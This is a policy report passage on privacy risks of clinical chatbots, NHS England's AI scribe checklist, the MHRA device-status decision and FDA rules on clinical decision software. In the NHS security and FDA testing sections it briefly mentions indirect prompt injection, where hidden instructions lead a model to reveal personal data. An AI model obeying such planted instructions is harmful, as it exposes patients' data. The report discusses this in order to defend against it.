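The Streams transfer was a single large event that a reviewer could have examined in advance, but a clinician who asks a chatbot for advice reveals facts about a patient one message at a time, sometimes to a company that has no contract with the hospital. Leaving out names and record numbers is a common precaution. In the United States, HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, but the remaining facts can still identify someone when combined.

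K-anonymity is one measure of this risk. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying facts in it, such as age and sex, appears in at least k records. Suppose a clinic lists eight patients by sex and age group only: three women in their 60s, two women in their 70s and three men in their 60s. The smallest group has two people, so k is 2.

Now suppose four of the eight have diabetes, but only one of them is a woman in her 60s. A doctor asks a chatbot about her in three messages:

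| The doctor adds | Patients who fit everything so far |
| --- | --- |
| The patient is a woman | 5 |
| She is in her 60s | 3 |
| She has diabetes | 1 |

Each fact alone fits at least four people at the clinic. Together they single her out, even though the doctor never typed her name.

Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated this process on a larger scale. They drew 5,000 patients at random from 133,262 computer-generated patient records. For each, they revealed up to 11 facts in an order based on how doctors present cases: age group, sex, race, ethnicity and marital status, then diagnoses, main medication, whether the patient had had a procedure or had an allergy, and the year of the first visit. After each fact, they counted how many of the 133,262 records still matched.

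By the end, 79.9% of the sampled patients matched fewer than five records, a common threshold for privacy risk, and 64.6% matched only their own. Among patients who crossed the threshold, the median number of facts needed was seven. It fell to four when the researchers revealed the rarest facts first. A doctor can put several facts in one message, so a patient could become identifiable within a few exchanges. A very rare diagnosis may be enough on its own to identify a patient.

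These percentages would not carry over directly to a real hospital. The records were synthetic, and links between real patients' conditions could make matching groups larger or smaller. The percentages also depend heavily on the size of the population. If the Royal Free's 1.6 million patients had the same mix of characteristics, a combination that matched four people in the simulation would match about 48 there. But someone who knew which clinic the doctor worked in could search a much smaller group.

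A low k does not mean that anyone has identified the patient. An attacker would still need the conversation, a set of records to compare it with and some knowledge of the person. Weatherhead and colleagues found no published case of anyone re-identifying a patient from a clinical chatbot conversation. But their main point, that checking each message separately misses the risk that builds up over the conversation, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

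The NHS now has a checklist for AI scribes, one type of product that uses language models. For a general chatbot, the Streams case and the simulation together suggest that a privacy review should establish:

- what the contract lets the provider do with conversations, whatever its public assurances
- whether testing with patient data has its own legal basis, separate from routine care
- who can read stored conversations, and when the provider deletes them
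- whether the model keeps details between sessions or the provider trains on them, since models can memorise and repeat training data
- how much staff typically reveal about one patient over a whole conversation

The hospital should repeat the review when any of these answers changes, for instance when the provider adds a memory feature or keeps conversations longer.

Weatherhead and colleagues recommend running a model on the hospital's own computers or using a cloud service that is bound by contract to comply with HIPAA. Either option limits who sees the conversation, but anyone who can read the logs can identify the patient just as easily from the facts in it. Neither option helps if staff use consumer chatbots without the hospital's knowledge.

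It is also unclear when a clinician should stop adding details. Safe Harbor requires that the organisation have no actual knowledge that the remaining facts could identify the patient, but Weatherhead and colleagues found no official guidance on how this applies to a chatbot. They suggest software that counts matching patients during the conversation and warns the clinician when the number gets low. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a ward. Staff could start to ignore frequent warnings, and withholding details could delay useful advice.

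## AI scribes in the English NHS: a checklist and a change of device status

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter for the clinician to check. NHS documents call this ambient voice technology. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has published a long checklist for hospitals that want a scribe, and it covers much of what went wrong with Streams. Hospitals have needed the checklist more since July 2026, when the MHRA decided that scribes that only do paperwork are not medical devices.

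AI scribes are spreading fast in the English NHS. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells NHS organisations to deploy them "at pace". It reports that in a study NHS England sponsored, clinicians' direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% and appointments became 8.2% shorter. In March 2026, hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire agreed to give a scribe to more than 10,000 clinicians, and they expect to use it in about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year (IT Brief UK, *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians*, 2026).

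### Fifteen months of changing advice

NHS England published the first version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), the guidance told hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess the effects on data protection. The UK government presented the guidance as encouragement to use scribes.

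In June NHS England sent out a much sterner notification. SSLMCs, a body that represents family doctors, lists its main points:

- Any scribe that summarises consultations needs at least Class I device status.
- Nobody should use a scribe that does not meet NHS standards.
- The organisation or clinician who uses a non-compliant scribe is liable for it.

The first point matched the MHRA's position at the time. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the agency treated software as a device if it summarised consultations for the patient's record.

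NHS England did not say which products met its standards. Pharmacy Business reported that David Wrigley of the British Medical Association asked for help choosing safe ones, because doctors lack the technical knowledge. NHS England responded with a registry on which suppliers certify their own compliance. Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, called this a "tactical response" in Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026).

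Meanwhile, ministers had come to see the device rules as an obstacle. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an expert commission on regulating AI in health care. An early task, according to the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, was to speed up access to scribes, with "regulatory uncertainty currently holding the tech back".

The MHRA said on 29 July 2026 that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. For the previous 13 months NHS England had told hospitals to refuse summarising scribes that lacked device status, and the legislation had not changed.

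### How a claim turns a scribe into a device

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) uses nine hypothetical products to explain the new boundary between medical devices and other products. Example 2, which is not a device, summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient, and the clinician checks the summary before saving it. Example 7 is identical in function, but it is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

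Both examples follow from the rule that a maker's stated purpose decides a product's status. MHRA does not give Example 7 a risk class, but it puts software in Class IIa if the maker claims it can support clinicians in diagnostic tasks. "Guides diagnosis" sounds very much like such a claim. A single claim in a brochure could therefore move a scribe from no device regulation to assessment by an approved body.

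A maker can't avoid device status just by adding a disclaimer. The scribe in Example 6 has a disclaimer that it offers no clinical suggestions, but it also has an "insights" option that proposes diagnoses and treatments, and MHRA still counts it as a device.

A scribe can draft a discharge letter from the patient's record without counting as a medical device. It can also suggest the clinical code for a condition the doctor named aloud, but that example does not cover working out a diagnosis nobody mentioned. It is a device if it decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without asking the clinician.

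Scribes built on large language models don't always stay within their stated purpose. They sometimes invent information, and because the models can follow many kinds of instruction, a user may be able to ask for a diagnosis that the maker never meant the product to give. The MHRA does not think such mistakes or misuse automatically create a new intended purpose, but it expects makers to design against them before resorting to warnings. A hospital therefore has to find out what its scribe can do as well as what the maker says it is for.

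MHRA leaves the safe use of non-device scribes outside its guidance and refers readers to NHS England. (The FDA draws its own line around software that supports clinical decisions, using different tests.)

### One hospital works through the checklist

Suppose a hospital wants a summarising scribe for its neurology clinics. It would start with NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, which the law firm Bird & Bird dates to 29 July 2026. The guidance addresses the hospital's chief information officer and chief clinical information officer. By the end, they should have these documents:

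| Document | Who produces it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCB0129 safety file | The supplier | Hazards in the product, and the argument that it is safe enough to sell |
| DCB0160 safety file | The hospital | Hazards of using it in these clinics, with a safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan |
| Data protection impact assessment | The hospital | Why and how the scribe uses patients' data, the risks and the measures against them |
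| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | The supplier | Clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use |
| Data Security and Protection Toolkit | Each for itself | A regular self-assessment against NHS data security standards |
| Cyber Essentials certificate | Each for itself, through a certification body | Basic defences against common attacks |

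The hospital first names a clinical safety officer, who, according to SSLMCs, must be registered with a professional body and trained in the DCB0160 standard. A large hospital probably employs someone suitable already. SSLMCs calls it unrealistic for every family practice to appoint one, since practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. It wants integrated care boards, which are regional NHS bodies, to fund a doctor who can do the job for many practices.

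To build the safety case, the officer asks the supplier for its DCB0129 file and for evidence of how often the scribe makes errors or leaves things out. DCB0129 applies to every digital health product in the NHS, so the supplier must meet it even if its scribe isn't a medical device. The officer then writes the hospital's own file.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the kind of error that belongs in the hazard log. A patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. The officer could log "scribe omits a negative" as a hazard, a wrong diagnosis as the possible harm, and a check of each letter against the original result as the control. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases,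 but in May 2026 it still listed them as support planned for 2026 and 2027.

**Assessing privacy.** The hospital has more guidance for this step, because NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* gives it a form to adapt. The hospital must state its legal basis for using the data and show that this use is necessary and proportionate. *Tandem Health NHS DPIA 2* (2025), an assessment for one commercial scribe, adds that the hospital must consult the Information Commissioner's Office before it starts if a high risk remains after all precautions. NHS England wants privacy specialists involved early enough to influence the purchase, whereas the Royal Free began its assessment of Streams after signing the contract.

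According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), a hospital does not need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe for that patient's own care, but it must be open about this. The Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian contributed to the advice. Before recording starts, the hospital should tell patients what it records, what the scribe produces and who will use it, and give them a chance to object.

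The people running the purchase check whether the supplier has correctly considered medical-device law and, if the AI scribe is a device, whether it is on the MHRA's register. They also check that the scribe connects to the hospital's electronic patient record, because staff who copy and paste notes can put them in the wrong patient's file.

Security depends mostly on the last three documents in the table. NHS England also recommends encryption, access controls and regular security audits. It warns of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the language model will read, for instance to make the model reveal personal data. But the guidance does not set a test for this attack or define an acceptable result.

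A pilot of an AI scribe can last up to four months and must still meet the other requirements. The hospital should consult its integrated care board and regional team before the pilot begins. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reports that one NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of a major US supplier's scribe after people raised concerns about its compliance.

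Once the scribe is in use, clinicians must review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. The hospital trains them to do so, audits notes and collects its own performance data instead of relying on the supplier's. It also checks whether the scribe works with different accents and speech impairments, and whether some patients start avoiding the clinic because of it. Staff report safety concerns through the hospital's incident system, which feeds a national database. If the scribe is a medical device, they also use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

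The hospital has to review any new function that might turn the scribe into a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from its digital chief and the head of the MHRA, also tells boards to secure contractual rights to check performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. These rights would help with the kind of overnight updates that were a problem for the relapse app.

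### What the hospital still has to decide

The checklist names the steps well and is usually clear about who takes them, but it is weaker on evidence. The neurology clinics must measure accuracy, but NHS England does not set an acceptable error rate or say how many notes to audit. A single error rate would be of little use anyway, because a missing "null" matters far more than a misspelt street name. The safety officer must decide which errors are tolerable and defend that decision in the safety case.

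The guidance also does not specify who can switch the scribe off. The hospital can refuse to buy it, and a four-month pilot ends on schedule. After that, the guidance calls for clear roles and accountability but leaves the hospital to decide who can suspend the scribe. A sensible hospital would give the safety officer that power and write down what would trigger a suspension, such as two serious errors of the same kind in a month.

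Much also depends on how carefully clinicians read the drafts. Stanciuc points out that a fluent, plausible note can pass a busy clinician's quick look before signing. When NHS England announced the registry, it said that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, but thorough checking will use some of that time. The guidance requires review but does not explain how to do it, for example whether the clinician should compare the summary with the transcript.

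The checklist does not mention research ethics review. This is reasonable for a hospital that only buys and uses a scribe, but the pilots and evaluations that NHS England encourages can closely resemble research. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an evaluation of one scribe that Great Ormond Street Hospital led at nine sites. At five of them, observers timed clinicians before and after they started using the scribe, and the supplier kept the product unchanged throughout the study. The report includes sample information leaflets and consent forms.

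If the neurology clinics ran a smaller version of this study during their pilot, they would not find out from the checklist whether to ask a research ethics committee first. In September 2026, the Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees health research in England, called for greater clarity about when activities involving AI count as research.

### What a place on the registry proves

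The national registry of suppliers, which had grown to 30 names by October 2026, saves hospitals time on this work by giving them each supplier's documents in one place. According to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, suppliers have to submit their DTAC assessment, evidence of benefit in the NHS, a video of the product in use and an account of how they monitor performance.

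NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" on these submissions and does not endorse any supplier. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that all assurance and decision-making "sits with your local NHS organisation". A listing therefore shows that a supplier has submitted the required evidence, but not that anyone at NHS England has judged whether the hazard log is thorough or the privacy claims are true.

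People already treat the list as more than this. NHS England's guidance calls it an "accepted list of suppliers", and the headline on its launch announcement said that the NHS "backs" AI notetaking. In a 2026 tender for a scribe, Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust required all bidders to be "certified under" the registry. The trust may well do its own checks, and using the list as a minimum is sensible. But a hospital that relies on the list alone is making the same mistake as one that relies on a device certificate.

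The registry's entry rules are also confusing. The official notice, which NHS England last published on the day of the MHRA's decision, still says that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", while the guidance for hospitals asks for MHRA registration only "as applicable". A supplier whose scribe only summarises can hardly meet the notice's requirement honestly, since the MHRA now says such a product is not a medical device.

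Suppliers' claims about device status have been hard for outsiders to verify. The 2026 preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a search, carried out in the first half of November 2025, for scribes that UK clinicians might come across. The researchers used search engines, NHS procurement sites, commercial catalogues, suppliers' own materials and the MHRA's register, and found 118 products. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers could definitely find only six of these on the register under the same company or a clearly linked one.

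Data protection claims were much more common. The researchers found a statement about data protection or the GDPR for 88 products, but rarely found supporting evidence, such as an impact assessment or details of safeguards specific to the UK.

The preprint does not show that most scribes in NHS clinics were breaking the rules. Only 46 products were clearly available in the UK or the NHS, and 15 were not accessible to UK users. A supplier could also have had device status without advertising it. The four availability categories add up to 121 products, not 118, and the published percentages fit 121 better, but this makes little difference to the results.

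The researchers collected their data before the registry opened, so some documents may now be easier to find. Since the July decision, many of these scribes no longer need the device status that the researchers looked for. The decision did not solve the privacy problem, because a hospital still needs proof of where recordings go and how long the supplier keeps them.

### The dispute over the July decision

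Doctors' and patients' representatives criticised the MHRA's decision. The Royal College of Physicians argued that scribes are "inference machines", because the software has to infer what is important to write a summary. In an example Stanciuc gives, one scribe left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medication. An omission like that can change a patient's treatment, even if the scribe never recommends anything.

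The MHRA replies, in effect, that a document can be useful for medical decisions without having a medical purpose of its own, and compares a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. Under current law, the MHRA has the better argument, because the legal test concerns what the maker intends. The college objects that similar products may face different rules because of their marketing, as Examples 2 and 7 show. This objection is stronger as a reason to change the test than as an argument about current law.

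The regulator's main defence is clarity. In HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had been asking when a scribe counts as a medical device. The industry body techUK argues for proportionate regulation. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) describes device status for scribes as a "cautionary, interim position" and objects to identical requirements for a scribe and an algorithm that reads scans. But British device law never treated the two identically, because the maker of a basic scribe could self-certify and the maker of diagnostic software generally could not.

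Most scribes would only have had to self-certify in Class I, so critics can overstate what patients have lost. Stanciuc, for example, writes that scribes now fall outside a regime that would test them for safety and effectiveness before use. Class I status also does not prevent errors in use. Fortune (2025) reported in July on a Class I AI tool whose mistakes, including a false diagnosis, entered a patient's record because the practice apparently failed to correct them.

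The more serious loss comes after sale, when the maker of a non-device scribe has no duty under device law to monitor it in use or report serious incidents. A hospital that wants this protection has to write those duties into the contract. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across England, found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to rely on. It opened an investigation into scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications.

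techUK points out that trusts can still insist on device status when they buy. That offers less protection than it seems to. A supplier could qualify a summarising scribe only by giving it a medical purpose, for instance by claiming that it guides diagnosis, and the claim might then push the product into Class IIa. A trust would do better to ask directly for the things it wants, such as incident reports, error rates and notice of updates.

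BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also objected to relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. One concern is lossy compression, in which the software discards sound it classifies as inessential before transcribing the rest. A clinician who reads the note may have no way of knowing what the software discarded.

In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a family doctor and clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, agrees that clinicians need help but argues that the missing safeguard is training in how to read the output critically. His employer has an interest in that answer, though NHS England's checklist also requires training. Training would help a doctor notice an invented prescription, but it would not help a hospital discover that the same error was happening in 20 other clinics.

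Patients often have no chance to catch an AI scribe's mistakes because they don't know one was used. In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults from April 2026. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there probably wasn't one. Of all those polled, 81% wanted staff to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent before using it, which is more than NHS rules require.

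Healthwatch England also collected 44 accounts from patients, some of whom had found errors that their clinicians had missed. Because these patients chose to come forward, their accounts cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are. Healthwatch England says it is still unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. The safety investigators do not expect to report until summer 2027.

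## The United States: where the FDA draws the line around clinical software

In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker claims. Under US law, it also depends on what data the software uses and whether a clinician can check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that these tests come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some software from the legal definition of a device.

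The exemption covers some decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. The FDA interprets the exemption in guidance that is not legally binding. It revised that guidance in January 2026, and more products can now reach hospitals without FDA review.

### Four criteria and an antibiotic tool

Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that helps doctors choose antibiotics. The tool takes a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics from the record, compares them with treatment guidelines and lists three suitable drugs. The table applies the FDA's reading of the criteria to this tool, using Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the official text.

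| Criterion | Why the tool meets it | A change that could make it fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from laboratory tests and sensors | It uses symptoms and medical history | It also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the bacteria |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Doctors and published guidelines accept that this information is relevant | It relies on a score from the maker's unpublished research |
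| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | The doctor gets options to consider | It sends its advice straight to patients |
| The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software | It shows the data and the guideline behind each option | The doctor has to act before there is time to check |

Much monitoring software fails the first criterion. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. The relapse app tracks movement and sleep around the clock for a medical purpose, so it would very probably fail this criterion even if it explained its score clearly.

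To apply the fourth criterion, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must decide. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. A doctor treating a mild skin infection has time to read the tool's reasoning, but a doctor treating suspected sepsis may not. Whether the same code is a device could therefore depend on which of these uses its maker intends.

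The FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so a single product can be partly a device. A hospital that asks a supplier whether a product is a medical device needs an answer for each function it plans to use.

### What changed on 6 January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, the antibiotic tool would have been a device if it named one drug instead of three. The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

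In their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law here. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The agency can reverse that choice without Congress.

The FDA also dropped its earlier position that any risk score for a specific disease makes software a device. One of its new examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for this software, but the agency would supervise it if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not say how it would treat cases between those two, such as a prediction for the next month.

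The FDA does not intend to regulate software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the report. It would still regulate the software if it analysed the scan itself. In Britain, by contrast, the MHRA treats a scribe that proposes diagnoses as a device even if a clinician checks them.

On the same day, the agency relaxed its policy on wellness products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose can now avoid being classed as a device if its maker intends the readings solely for wellness. The sensing must be non-invasive and must not pose a risk that calls for regulatory controls. The maker must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device or use it to guide specific medical action. The maker must also have validated any readings that look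 like clinical values.

The FDA had earlier sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter arguing that a blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic. Gonzalez and Newberger say the revision "guts" that letter. They also find the new rules on alerts confusing. A wellness product may suggest that users see a health professional but may not tell them that a reading is abnormal.

Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives an example of a wellness product, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help its wearer judge activity and recovery. It would stop being a wellness product if its functions implied medical use. A hospital that buys one as a cheap patient monitor therefore can't assume that anyone has checked it for that purpose.

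The FDA issued both revisions without seeking public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. It then replaced the decision-support guidance with a new version on 29 January.

According to Akin Gump, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 6 January. In that guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2017), the FDA asked for a valid association between the software's output and the patient's condition, and for evidence that the software delivers the expected technical and clinical data. Akin Gump says the guidance had never changed what makers had to submit, and that the FDA gave no reason for the withdrawal. The loss may matter most to makers who no longer need FDA review, because they have one less official description of good evidence to follow.

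### Which duties a maker loses

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that makers of software outside the device definition do not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale. Enforcement discretion has much the same effect while it lasts. Neither changes privacy duties, which come from other laws.

| Maker's duty | Supervised device | Device under enforcement discretion | Not a device |
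| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get FDA review before sale, if the type of device requires it | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Follow FDA rules on quality management | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Report serious incidents to the FDA | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Meet device cybersecurity law, where it applies | Yes | Not enforced | No |
| Let clinicians check the basis for recommendations | Not a general condition of device status | Yes, to qualify for discretion | Yes, to stay outside the definition |
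| Protect identifiable patient data it handles for a hospital, under HIPAA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid deceptive claims, under consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hospital should ask which of the table's two right-hand columns applies, even though they look similar. Congress has exempted the antibiotic tool if it lists several drugs and meets all four criteria. If the tool names one drug, its maker depends on a policy that the FDA could change during the hospital's contract.

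The hospital's legal duties stay the same when a tool is no longer regulated as a device, but they become harder to carry out because the maker may no longer have a file of test results prepared for a regulator. The hospital would have to use its contract with the maker to obtain evidence and incident reports, as with a non-device scribe in England.

### Was the January change justified?

The best argument for the change is that the old rule made some clinical software worse without making anyone safer. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports criticism that the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" into their tools. If guidelines recommended only one antibiotic for a patient, a maker who wanted to avoid device status had to add drugs that the doctor should not choose.

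The 2022 guidance relied heavily on Congress's use of the plural "recommendations". Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The new policy treats makers of wearables more evenly. Gonzalez and Newberger say that small, cautious companies used to ask the FDA about their products and learn that the products were devices, while large technology companies sold similar features without FDA regulation.

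The strongest objection to the change concerns validation. A doctor can see from a clear explanation which facts went into a score, but not how often the score is wrong. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome lighter rules for low-risk software, but they wonder whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated the software.

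The exemption for single recommendations also depends on whether the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one, and according to the National Law Review, the FDA does not explain how it will decide this. In practice the maker decides first, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its answer is the only appropriate one. A doctor who is shown only one drug also sees no alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider.

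Consultation might have resolved some of the guidance's unclear points. The National Law Review found wording from the old policy on time-critical decisions that the FDA may have left in by mistake. Covington notes that the FDA presented the revision as an AI measure, but the guidance does not mention AI or explain how the criteria apply to a medical chatbot for clinicians. Covington does not see the revision as a fundamental shift toward deregulation, because the FDA kept most of its existing policy on decision support.

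I think the FDA was right to stop requiring lists of options. But it could still have asked makers to publish their error rates in return for enforcement discretion, which would have given hospitals something to check.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, so its makers cannot test every possible output in advance. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page about the paper, stresses that the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and does not settle whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

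Few medical devices yet use generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported that none on the market did, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a narrow, clinician-supervised product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, in four levels:

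- it gives information without directing anyone, for instance a cardiovascular risk score
- it directs someone to act, for instance by urging a patient to seek emergency care
- it acts under a clinician's supervision
- it acts entirely by itself

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks lower than software that advises on adjusting insulin, even though both only give information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

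According to Innolitics, the FDA would look at what the software does, so a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not lower its score. The agency would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end up telling a patient what to do.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps in the scheme. The FDA does not say which generative AI functions are devices, how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or what evidence each risk level would require, so a maker could place its product on the grid and still not know which tests to run.

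In the testing the FDA describes, makers would first run the finished product through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. These could cover ten abilities, such as recognising an emergency, calculating a dose and performing equally well for patients with different accents. The maker might then compare the software's outputs with past cases, or run it in "shadow deployment", where it processes real patients' data but clinicians don't see the results. Higher-risk products might need a study in which the software influences care.

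### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics describes three possible monitoring methods: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance.

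Monitoring could catch failures that no study before launch would reveal. Many of these products will depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Katten, notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model too.

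Innolitics strongly supports the exchange and says premarket studies can bankrupt companies before they sell anything. It helps companies get devices through FDA review and has argued for this policy since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also leaves out the risk to patients. If the antibiotic tool goes on sale with weaker evidence, some patients could receive bad advice before the monitoring detects a problem.

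Lenz (2026) cautions in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA may need new legal powers to require this kind of monitoring. Lenz adds that the agency has been reluctant in practice to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, although its guidance allows this in some cases.

The FDA's published list of topics does not include patient privacy or ethics review, and neither is among the ten abilities the agency would test. One of the ten does relate to security, because it covers whether the software stays within its intended scope when someone tries to manipulate it, for instance through prompt injection.

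The omission matters because several of the proposed tests need real patients' data. Shadow deployment, for example, resembles the Royal Free's tests of Streams. A US hospital hosting such a test would have to work out separately what HIPAA allows and whether the test counts as research.

The FDA also suggests that companies could voluntarily file information about their general-purpose models with the agency, including where the training data came from and whether audit logs are available. A hospital's privacy officer would want to know both, but the agency would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it only with the model company's permission.

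### What doctors, hospitals and businesses want

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Three large organisations took different positions on the subject.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that, in comments on an earlier FDA draft about AI devices, the association welcomed clearer labels and information about how makers had validated their products, and urged the agency to finish the guidance. The labels and validation information would help a doctor decide whether to trust an output.

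The American Hospital Association (AHA) filed its recommendations with the FDA on 19 October 2026 (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, sent the previous December, it had asked for flexible rules with safeguards for privacy and patient safety. It warned that existing device rules do not fully account for bias, invented outputs and drift.

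The hospitals also want faster access to new products. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to 24x7, the association complained that this process limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at once. The association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, and the FDA later proposed a similar exchange.

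The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that include device makers, AI companies and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports using the two axes to guide risk management and decide how much evidence a product needs. But it does not want the axes to become a new set of device classes, and it wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the axes.

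The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products at different points on the grid. These would help hospitals too. More contentiously, it objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. According to Innolitics, the FDA rates such software as higher risk because patients may be unable to check the output. The Chamber replies that a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is very different from one that tells them to change their medication now.

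Doctors, hospitals and companies also disagree about who should check AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Healthcare Dive found that medical groups took a similar position on reporting in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, while device companies opposed new requirements.

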